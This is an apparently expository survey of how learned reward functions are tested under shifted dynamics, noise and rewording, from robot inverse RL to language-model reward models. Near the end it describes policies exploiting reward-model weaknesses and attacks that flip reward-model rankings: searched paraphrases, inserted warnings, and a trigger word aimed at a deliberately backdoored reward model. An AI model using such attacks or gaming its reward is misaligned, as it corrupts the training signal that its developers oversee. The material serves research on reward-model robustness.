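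Much current practice comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who ran five game-playing algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They found that comparing median scores reliably could take 50 to 100 runs, far more than most projects can do. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and using the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less affected by extreme scores than the mean and usually needs fewer runs than the median. They form the intervals by resampling runs separately within each game. This worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

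The interquartile mean can hide the failures that a transfer test is meant to find. In the example at the start of this section, 9% of fits lose 0.1 per item, but the interquartile mean of the regret over a large number of fits is exactly 0. Patterson and colleagues found the same problem with DQN, a standard algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs on one task. A set of ten runs would contain no such failure about 60% of the time, and the interquartile mean could discard any failures it did contain. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful for averaging over many environments, some of which are trivially easy or nearly impossible.

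### The spread is a result too

None of the fits in the sorting example has the average regret of 0.009. Someone who will fit the reward once and then use it needs to know that there is a 9% chance of losing 0.1 per item. A confidence interval doesn't show this, because it measures uncertainty about the average and shrinks as fits are added. Patterson and colleagues suggest also reporting a *tolerance interval*, a range that should contain a stated share of individual results, such as 90%. Adding fits doesn't shrink this interval to nothing, because individual results still vary as much as before.

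*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) looks at the spread of returns from a single policy. In its example, one robot cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while another always cooks a decent breakfast. Their average return is the same, but most people would prefer the second robot.

One study ran each trained policy 256 times and measured how much its return varied. On a simulated running robot with observation noise, the standard algorithm TD3 had an average return of 2,858, and the study's own algorithm, R-ES, which was designed to favour consistency, had 2,947. The typical deviation between runs of the same policy was 230 for TD3 and 127 for R-ES. The noise was the same in training and testing, so these figures don't show how the spread changes when test conditions differ from training conditions.

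They propose scoring policies by

average return − α · spread,

where α expresses how much the user dislikes inconsistency. Their main measure of spread is the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the median. This resists outliers, but it would overlook the burnt eggs in their own example. Since 85% of breakfasts are equally superb, the median distance is 0. The same would happen with the 9% of bad fits, so a tester who cares about rare failures should report how often they occur and how much they cost.

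### Winning on a lucky seed

When researchers try many rewards and keep the best, they tend to keep a lucky one. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the ten will score about 0.15 above the true average, but this advantage will vanish on new seeds. If the candidates' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner will score about 0.34 above average at first and about 0.28 above average on new seeds.

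Cardenoso and Caarls tested whether rewards selected using one seed work as well on others. They ran their search ten times. Each run compared dozens of candidate rewards, always training policies with seed 42, and selected one. They then trained new policies on the selected rewards with four seeds not used in the search. In one version of their method, the search could use a measure of success chosen by people. With that version, the ten selected rewards for the four-legged robot gave an average speed of 8.12 on seed 42 but 7.01 on the new seeds, about the same as the 7.04 from a handwritten reward. The speed from the best of the ten fell from 8.77 to 7.49.

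They suggest that their method may produce rewards that overfit the seed used in the search. EUREKA, an older method they also tested, often did better on the new seeds. Its average for the same robot rose from 5.28 to 5.55. Selection can't explain a rise, but seed 42 may have been unlucky for EUREKA. The published results don't include the handwritten reward's score on seed 42, which would have helped show whether that seed was unusually easy or hard.

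The 7.49 is probably too high as well. Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best of the ten rewards by its average on the four new seeds, so those seeds were no longer a fresh test of that reward. A fair score for it would require another set of new seeds.

*Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that uses a different set of seeds at each of three stages. The procedure searches for learning algorithms, but searching for rewards poses the same problem. The first set of seeds guides the search, the second rescores the candidates so that the researchers can choose among them, and the third tests the chosen ones. The scores also subtract the standard deviation between seeds from the average, so an algorithm can't win through a few excellent runs alone.

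For learned rewards, the demonstrations and noise draws need the same separation. If every candidate reward is tested on the same recording of sensor errors, the one that scores best may just happen to suit those errors. Retraining its policy with new seeds won't reveal this unless the errors change too.

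## What have experiments on reward transfer found?

Most experiments on reward transfer use simulators. Researchers fit a reward to an expert whose true reward they know, change something in the simulator, train a new policy on the fitted reward, and score that policy by the true reward. Fitted rewards have sometimes worked in new mazes and on damaged robots where policies copied from the expert failed. Many other fitted rewards did not produce a good policy even in the environment they were fitted in.

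### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Two of the standard tests come from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL). The method trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that learns to behave like the expert, and the other is a *discriminator* that learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

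D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The h terms are there to absorb potential shaping, the payments for entering a state that later charges cancel. After training, the researchers keep g as the reward and throw h away.

In this version g depends only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, it could include shaping, because in a predictable environment the action determines the next state. The reward could then fail when the dynamics change, like the shaped reward for turning towards the ring road. If f can be any function of state and action, its ideal value is the logarithm of the probability that the expert chose the action. This is also the formula for the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derived for this type of expert, and it mostly rewards an agent for repeating what the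 expert did.

Fu and colleagues proved that a state-only reward avoids this problem under certain conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the expert must follow a maximum causal entropy policy, and the dynamics must link every pair of states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy then equals the true reward plus a constant, so it works under any dynamics. The proof doesn't cover a driver who dislikes turning the wheel, because that part of the reward depends on the action.

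Results on a small random problem with 16 states and 4 actions matched the theory. After the dynamics changed completely, a policy optimised for the state-only reward did as well as one optimised for the true reward. A policy optimised for a reward that could depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour.

The two larger tests used neural networks. In the first, a point had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently got the point to the goal. Copied policies and action-dependent rewards sent it down the old path, which was now blocked.

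In the second test, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged robot called an "ant", which then had to run. With policies trained on the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, averaging a return of 130 over five runs. A copied policy got −59, and policies trained with the same algorithm on the true reward got 316. The AIRL-trained policies therefore did far better than the copied one, but got only 41% of the return that the true reward produced.

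The state-only restriction can also lower performance in the environment where the reward was learned. On a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, AIRL's return was 1,840 without the restriction, about the same as the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with it. The drops in return on three other robots were much smaller.

### A second attempt at the same tests

In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests and added one with an ant whose legs were twice the normal length. Their method, also called OPIRL, keeps AIRL's form of discriminator but learns from stored experience, so it needs fewer simulator steps. The table gives average returns over five seeds. The f-IRL method fits a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

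| What the agent used at the target | Maze, wall moved | Ant, legs doubled | Ant, front legs shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419 | 730 |
| OPIRL reward | −14.4 | 2,024 | 622 |
| f-IRL reward | −120.0 | 554 | 463 |
| AIRL reward | −44.4 | −43 | −9 |
| Best copied policy | −32.1 | −4 | −39 |

Training on OPIRL's reward achieved 85% of the return from training on the true reward for the ant with shortened legs, and 37% for the ant with doubled legs. The second figure is uncertain because the returns behind it averaged 2,024 with a spread of 1,434.

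AIRL had already failed in the source environment, the ordinary ant, so its scores can't show whether its rewards transfer, even though they seem to contradict the 2017 results. With 16 demonstrations and a million simulator steps, its own policy had a return of 22 on the ordinary ant, compared with the expert's 4,875. Hoshino and colleagues attribute this to too little interaction with the simulator, so the AIRL row is mainly evidence that AIRL learns slowly.

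### Rewards that fail where they were learned

IRL methods like AIRL train a policy and a reward together, as do most methods that learn from people's choices. Researchers have often judged the reward by how well that policy performs, but the policy learned from every version of the reward during training. The final version alone may not be enough to train a new policy from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested reward transfer in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first learned a reward from preferences. A policy called the *sampler* produced clips of behaviour, a labeller compared pairs of clips, and the reward model was fitted to those comparisons. The sampler then trained on the updated reward and produced more clips. The labeller was a program that compared clips using the Bradley–Terry formula and the true reward. Afterwards, they froze the learned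 reward and trained a new policy on it, the *relearner*, in the same environment with the same algorithm.

The HalfCheetah experiments varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, but always used 2,000 comparisons per reward. Each training budget had ten fitted rewards, with five relearners trained on each reward, or 50 relearners per budget.

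With more training, the samplers' true returns rose while the relearners' fell. Testing only the samplers would have suggested that more training produced a better reward.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips are the cause. A well-trained sampler runs well nearly all the time, so almost all the clips in an example dataset from the largest budget showed good running. The dataset from the smallest budget included bad, middling and good running. A new policy starts out flailing, and a reward model trained on few clips of flailing can't be used to judge which kind is closer to running. The sorting example had a similar problem because a more skilled expert took fewer bad items, which left less evidence of how bad those items were.

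This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a small grid world. There, extra sampler training moved the fitted reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC, but relearners did no worse.

### Spurious rewards and ensembles

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows a failure more clearly. A wall with a two-square gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an "inside" half and an "outside" half, and the agent gets its reward for staying inside. Samplers usually stay inside, so the data contain little about the outside. The reward network still assigns every outside square a value, and with so little data to constrain those values, a few can be higher than any inside.

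With a single reward network, the relearners' results varied widely across 20 seeds. Some did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearners' best policies directly instead of training them, so the training algorithm can't explain these results.

The remedy was an *ensemble* of five networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. Their outputs were put on a common scale and averaged to give the reward. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about the same with or without the ensemble, so neither the problem nor the remedy was visible in their scores.

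Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes. Suppose a network has no data on 200 squares whose true value is 0, and its errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of its 200 estimates will be about 8.2 on average. With five independent networks, the standard deviation of the averaged error falls to 3/√5, or about 1.3, and the highest estimate falls to about 3.7. If the best square inside is worth 5, the agent goes outside with the single network but not with the ensemble.

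An ensemble does not help with mistakes that all its members share. If five models of the sorter's reward learn c from the same 100 choices, they will all give about the same c, and if those choices happen to be misleading, the average will be misleading too.

### The same failure in inverse reinforcement learning

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards fitted to demonstrations fail in the same way. They used a standard adversarial method to learn a reward for each robot from 100 expert trajectories, then trained new policies on the final reward in the same environment. The new policies' returns were negative on the ant, and on three other robots the policies stopped improving well short of the expert's performance.

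Older IRL methods found a new best policy after every change to the reward, so the final reward had already passed this test. Newer methods save time by improving one policy a little after each change. The discriminator then only has to correct that policy's current mistakes and can lose what it learned about earlier mistakes.

The remedy has three main parts: continuing to train the discriminator on stored behaviour from all earlier policies, using five discriminators and five policies, and occasionally restarting the policies from scratch. On the ant, these changes raised the correlation between the fitted and true rewards from 0.14 to 0.67. Restarts seem to matter most. Adding only restarts to the standard method, still with five policies, gave a correlation of 0.63, while leaving them out of the full method gave 0.25. Metz and colleagues found that a high correlation doesn't guarantee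 a good policy, but here the retrained policies also improved greatly.

Training on the improved rewards was still slow, so Sapora and colleagues added a shaping term. They searched for it by trial and error, testing 64 candidates in each of 300 generations and favoring those that made a new policy learn quickly. Finding one shaping term this way took 19,200 partial training runs, which is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute. With shaping, retrained policies matched or beat the expert on two of the robots.

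AIRL removes shaping and EvIL adds it back, but the two approaches are consistent because EvIL's shaping depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If a change in the dynamics sends the agent to a different state, the shaping terms change too and still cancel out. An action-dependent reward that has absorbed shaping instead keeps the terms that suited the old dynamics.

Sapora and colleagues also tested two shifts. In the first, the robot took a random action 5% of the time. In the second, they drew new limb sizes and joint ranges to make ten variations of each robot. EvIL did best under both shifts, followed by its unshaped version and then behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning's performance dropped far more with the new limb sizes and joint ranges than with the random actions.

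All of the discriminators in EvIL and the reward networks in McKinney and colleagues' grid took only states as input, as Fu and colleagues recommended. So this restriction doesn't prevent retraining failures. It addresses shaping, but these failures come from behaviour that the reward model wasn't trained on or has forgotten.

### Rewards with no guidance away from the demonstrations

A reward can be highest in the right place and still give little guidance to an agent that starts far away. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this in *BC-IRL* as a common fault of maximum entropy methods, including AIRL. These methods raise the reward along the demonstrated paths and lower it elsewhere. In one task, four demonstrations crossed a plane to a goal in the centre. The fitted reward was high along an X and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave no direction to an agent that started between the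 arms of the X.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It takes a training step with the current reward, measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, and calculates what small change to the reward would have reduced that gap. It then makes that change and repeats. In the same task, the reward it learned sloped smoothly towards the goal from every side.

From new starting points, policies trained on the BC-IRL reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for policies trained on the AIRL reward. But when Szot and colleagues gave the AIRL policies three times as much training, that figure fell to 0.08. Most of the gap therefore came from how fast policies learned from each reward.

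A robot-arm task comes closer to the graded tests described earlier. The expert reached for goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used three larger cubes that contained it. The original cube fills about 51% of the smallest test cube, 12.5% of the middle one and 5% of the largest. The table shows how often the arm reached the goal.

| What moved to the new goals | 0.25 m cube | 0.40 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
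|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| AIRL's own policy, copied | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Behaviour cloning, copied | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the middle cube, a policy retrained on the AIRL reward succeeds far more often than AIRL's copied policy. In the largest cube, this advantage disappears. Testing in only one of these cubes would give a misleading picture of what the AIRL reward can do.

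The 42-point gap between the two rewards in the largest cube comes from three seeds. If the paper's ±16 points for BC-IRL is a standard deviation, as it is in the results for the original goals, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 82 points. In another task, with a three-fingered robot, Szot and colleagues spread the starting positions up to five times as widely. Neither reward got worse, so that range was too narrow to find a limit.

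These results don't contradict the theoretical finding that fitted rewards transfer automatically to new starting states. That finding assumes that the reward is right wherever the agent might go and that someone can find the best policy for it. A network fitted to a few paths and trained for a limited time meets neither condition.

### Habits mistaken for goals

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, argue that errors also arise when researchers pool demonstrations from several experts, because the fitted reward can pick up one expert's habits. If most of the recorded experts take the same path to a goal, the fitted reward assigns value to the path itself and will be a poor guide for an agent whose path is blocked.

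Their remedy keeps each expert's data separate and adds a penalty to the fit. The penalty is zero if scaling the whole reward slightly up or down would not improve the fit to any one expert's data. A reward for a goal the experts share can meet this condition, but a reward for one expert's favourite path will be too weak for that expert and too strong for the others.

Ovinnikov and colleagues fitted rewards for five simulated robots and retrained policies after randomly changing physical properties such as body mass and friction. Policies trained with the penalty had higher true returns than those trained without it or with a generic smoothness penalty. When they changed body mass by progressively larger amounts, the penalty helped over a wide range for three robots and made little difference for the other two.

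The gain may be smaller than it looks. The researchers tried several strengths for the penalty and reported the best ones for each robot. If they chose these by performance on the changed robots, part of the gain is luck that would disappear on new seeds. Returns also varied widely between runs. On the ant, plain AIRL averaged 581 over five seeds, with a spread of 1,049. The "different experts" were copies of one trained policy with random noise added to some of their actions, so the test didn't include people who want slightly different things.

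### What a varied source adds

Demonstrations from several environments can also help. In the 20-seed comparison by Villin and colleagues described in the first section, rewards learned from ten evenly varied environments did far better than cloning, while a reward learned from a single environment did worse.

Their rewards could depend on actions, so the single-environment result fits what Fu and colleagues found in their small random problem. Fu and colleagues address this by forbidding the reward from depending on actions, which works if the true reward doesn't depend on them either. The other paper allows this dependence and uses varied environments to expose the errors, which works if the environments differ in the right ways.

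GAIL is a popular imitation method that, much like AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator, and some researchers have used that discriminator as a reward. Fu and colleagues warned in 2017 that a fully trained GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, because it can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert, and so contains no reward. The new results from Villin and colleagues also support this warning. When they optimised new policies for GAIL's rewards, the worst regret was 26.6 with evenly varied environments and 96.1 with unevenly varied ones. Cloning scored 15.1 and 20.0 on the same scale.

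### How far to trust these results

Some findings recur across methods and research groups. Copied policies do badly after a large change in the body or the layout. Fitted rewards can do much better, but they usually fall short of the true reward. McKinney and colleagues and Sapora and colleagues independently found, with different kinds of data, that a good policy at the end of reward learning does not prove that the reward can train another one.

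The rankings of particular methods are less reliable. Every paper here that introduces a method reports that its method transfers best, and AIRL, the usual comparison, has done well or badly depending on who ran it and for how long. Most of the comparisons use three to five seeds. Only McKinney and colleagues trained several policies on each of several fitted rewards, which is necessary to tell whether the reward or the training run is unreliable. All the experts in these tests were computer programs with known rewards, so the results provide little evidence about rewards fitted to people.

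### Does one kind of shift predict another?

In the tests by Hoshino and colleagues, f-IRL's reward came second to OPIRL's on both altered ants, but in the maze it did worse than every other reward and every copied policy. Its ranking on new bodies was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with a new layout. In EvIL, by contrast, the three methods finished in the same order with random actions as with new limbs.

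The ranking of methods can also depend on how the source environments vary. The imitation method that Villin and colleagues trained on many environments easily beat cloning when those environments varied evenly, but did worse when they varied unevenly, with a worst regret of 24.5 compared with 20.0 for cloning.

The sorting example shows why we shouldn't expect success under new dynamics to carry over to noisier data. Suppose the sorter's arm wears out and drops half the items it picks up, with no gain or loss from the dropped items. This halves the expected gains and losses from taking an item, so the best policy stays the same whatever c is. All the fits with c between 1/9 and 9 therefore pass this test with no regret. But at ε = 0.3, the fit with c = 1 loses 0.1 per item, which the first test can't reveal. Success on noisier data can also fail to carry over to new dynamics, as with the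 two drivers who behave alike in any fog but differently on ice.

A shift tests a learned reward only in situations where the shift changes which actions are best, and those situations differ from one shift to another. Good results with new agent bodies and new mazes are therefore weak evidence about how well a reward will work with worse sensors.

### The missing test with noisy sensors

None of the experiments described so far fits a reward once, freezes it, and tests it as observation noise rises. EvIL's random actions add noise to what the robot does rather than what it observes, and only one noise level was tested. Ovinnikov and colleagues increased a disturbance in steps, but the disturbance was a change in body mass. Parac and colleagues varied sensor noise, but their agents learned a new reward machine at each level.

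Anyone who runs the missing test with a neural-network reward will have to choose the network's inputs. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the reward network took the robot's observations as input. If a tester adds noise to those observations, the policy gets less accurate information about the world, and the reward network gets the kind of input that produces spurious rewards, because it is unlike the training data.

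Even a perfectly fitted reward can go wrong this way. Suppose a reward is 1 when an arm is within 0.1 metres of a target along a rail, and the arm's position is measured by a sensor with a random error of 0.1 metres. An arm exactly on target gets the reward 68% of the time, and an arm 0.2 metres away, which should get nothing, gets it 16% of the time. To test the reward itself, the tester can compute it from the true state in the simulator and add noise only to the policy's observations. A robot that has to compute its reward from its own sensors would need the harder test, with noise in both the reward's inputs and the policy's observations.

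## How are reward models for language models tested on shifted and noisy inputs?

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit it to pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), training adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

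We could calculate regret for the sorter because we knew c, but nobody knows the true reward for a tactful apology or a useful summary. Testers therefore mostly measure *accuracy*, the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response marked as better. Maths and code are partial exceptions, because an answer key or software tests can show whether a response is correct.

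| What changes | Example | What a good reward model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | A rater clicks on the wrong response | Recover the choices raters meant to make |
| Wording | Typos or synonyms appear in a response | Rank the responses as before |
| Subject | A model fitted to chat has to score algebra | Rank the algebra answers correctly |
| Policy | Training produces responses unlike those in the data | Keep good responses above bad ones |

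### Errors in the labels

Random labelling errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose response A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, so people choose A 88% of the time, but random errors reverse 10% of the recorded choices. A then wins 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%, of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.4 points. With enough data, the model still scores A higher.

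Errors that raters share are more harmful, as they were in Perdikis's grid. If raters tend to pick the longer response regardless of its content, more data only strengthens the link between length and reward. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *reWordBench* that a policy trained against the reward will exploit such patterns.

Errors in the test labels lower the accuracy that even a perfect model can reach. To reduce them, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a different check for each subject. For factual questions, two language models judged each response separately, and the benchmark kept it only if they agreed. Software checked whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For maths, the team took a majority vote and then checked every item by hand. The factual labels are probably less reliable than the maths ones, because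 two models can make the same mistake.

Automatic labels can make accuracy hard to interpret. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) built pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. It labelled a generated answer as the worse one if the answer scored too low on similarity to the reference answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, matched only 28% of these labels, compared with 50% for random guessing. It matched 62% of human labels on pairs about harmlessness. The 28% result is far enough below chance to suggest a systematic cause, such as wrong labels or a difference in style between the two sets of answers, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

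### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Wu and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a popular benchmark from 2024, and altered them in 28 ways. Some changes put the text in quotation marks. Others simulated everyday noise, such as typos, speech-recognition errors, or the effects of translating the text into Spanish and back five times. Most changes affected both responses, so the ranking should have stayed the same even if the style got worse.

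All ten reward models tested lost accuracy when RewardBench's inputs were changed, and some fell below chance on certain changes. In the benchmark's maths pairs, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading, so a model could pick the right answer by its format. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output a plain score, the one that did best on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so the original benchmark was a poor guide to which model to choose.

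To make a model more stable, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. With r for the score, x for the prompt, y for the response, y′ for its paraphrase and s for the rating in the data, training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

| Subject and model | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, altered text |
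|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Chat, with penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Safety, standard | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Safety, with penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in both subjects, but in safety, the model with the penalty was still less accurate on altered text than the model without it. The models of road users showed the same difference between stability and quality.

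*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) extends rewording tests to models that judge recorded behaviour against a written instruction. It swaps words, rearranges sentences, and switches between describing an action and describing its goal. Models trained specifically to give rewards changed their judgements less than general-purpose ones, and size alone did not make a model stable. Some models were accurate on average but changed their judgements when the wording changed, while others were consistently wrong.

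### A small design choice with a large effect

Two common designs respond very differently to new wording. An *explicit* reward model converts the language model's internal summary of the prompt and response into a score:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h is the summary, a long list of numbers, and u is a list of learned weights. An *implicit* reward model uses the probability of the response itself:

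r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the trained language model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same data. In a simple test, they trained both types to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both types learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still had 100% accuracy, but the implicit ones had about 2%.

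A score of 2% means the implicit models ranked nearly every pair backwards. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as a preferred one. The sorter had a similar problem when someone based the reward on the sensor's reading instead of the item's quality.

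The full-scale tests used six language models, with three seeds each. Here are the average accuracies for two training sets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (maths):

| Training set | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
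| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench's maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models trained on chat data did better than implicit ones on new wording but worse on new subjects. After training on maths data, both types scored close to chance on new subjects, so their results were about equal.

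Razin and colleagues treat RewardBench's maths pairs as a new subject for models trained on chat, and as new wording for models trained on maths. These are the pairs with the boxed answers, so the models' response to formatting may explain some of the gap between 98.8% and 51.5%. Repeating the test with the formats swapped would measure this effect.

They also ruled out the popular explanation that implicit models are weak because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but couldn't write a single valid route.

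Other designs also have trouble with new subjects. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that many reward models get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

### Searching for words that flip a preference

Random typos test a reward model on ordinary errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests changes chosen to flip the model's ranking of two responses. One attack finds the five words in each response that most affect its score, has GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning, and repeats this up to 15 times until the ranking flips. A simpler attack adds a warning ("this response may be harmful or misleading") to the better response and praise to the worse one. A third puts a trigger word in the prompt and targets a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its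 rankings when that word appears.

On the harmlessness pairs, paraphrasing flipped 41% of the rankings that the Skywork model had got right, and the added warnings and praise flipped 36%. The trigger word flipped 92.5% of the sabotaged model's correct rankings. Some of the flips caused by warnings may be reasonable, since a reader might also think less of an answer that ends with a warning that it is misleading.

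The correction experiments start from an accuracy of 100% on the original text and 0% on the altered text because the researchers kept only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. These figures therefore don't measure how robust the model is.

To repair the rankings, they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. One method suppresses the 200 features that altered text raises most. Another, called residual correction, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned adjustment to its score, based on all the features. These are the results of residual correction for the Skywork model on the harmlessness pairs:

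| Alteration in the test | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and praise seen in calibration | 96.1% | 81.3% |
| New warnings and praise | 96.9% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in calibration | 93.8% | 20.5% |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 96.9% | 17.8% |

The correction repairs most of the damage from added phrases but little from paraphrasing. The "unseen" alterations are new examples of the same two kinds, so they don't test the correction on other kinds of alteration. A harder test would also repeat the search for damaging paraphrases on the corrected model.

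### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. In most areas the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The Skywork model led the published table with 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

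Scores for the same model can differ between papers because the papers weight results differently. Malik and colleagues give each of the six areas equal weight. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports 87.0% for the Skywork model, which matches the model's average when each question has equal weight.

The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. It predicts training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring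 reward model rather than using the model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a worse mismatch. Among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

One reason is that optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, even when they are rare. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in 100 is terrible but contains a phrase that gets the top score. A random pair includes such a response only about 2% of the time, so the model's accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-4 sampling selects a terrible response 4% of the time, best-of-16 15% of the time and best-of-100 63% of the time. Training a language model on this reward can do more damage, because it can make the phrase common. This is the language-model version of the result that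 a reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others on its choices. As they optimised a language model's outputs more strongly against one of the trained reward models, the score it gave kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

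### Comparing reward with truth during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured the gap between reward and correctness. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 maths problems. The reward was the probability that an answer was correct, as estimated by a much larger "decision model" that did not see the answer key. They had *calibrated* this probability on answers from four other language models, so that about 80% of the answers given 0.8 should be correct. During training they also checked every answer against the key, but did not use the result as a reward. This gave them 25,600 checked answers per run, all written by Qwen3-1.7B as it changed during training.

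For comparison, they also trained with an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, taking its verdict from the probabilities it gave the option letters. They calibrated this judge in the same way. The table shows the average reward minus the share of correct answers, along with the policy's later accuracy on 500 separate problems.

| Reward used in training | Reward minus truth | Accuracy after training |
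|---|---|---|
| No training | | 72.2% |
| Coin flips | | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | −0.09 to −0.13 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | −0.04 to −0.06 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 0 | 76.9% |

The decision model's reward stayed slightly below the true value for all 100 training steps. It would have risen above the true value if the policy had learned to exploit the model. The decision model also ranked answers better than the ordinary judge did. When exactly one of eight answers was right, it gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the judge.

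Yet the policy trained with the better reward was only 1.3 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the training method, which samples eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a reward that better ranked right answers above wrong ones could not help. The comparison also cancels any error that is the same for all eight answers, just as adding 10 to every score changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula. Some of the decision model's advantage in calibration therefore had no effect on the policy.

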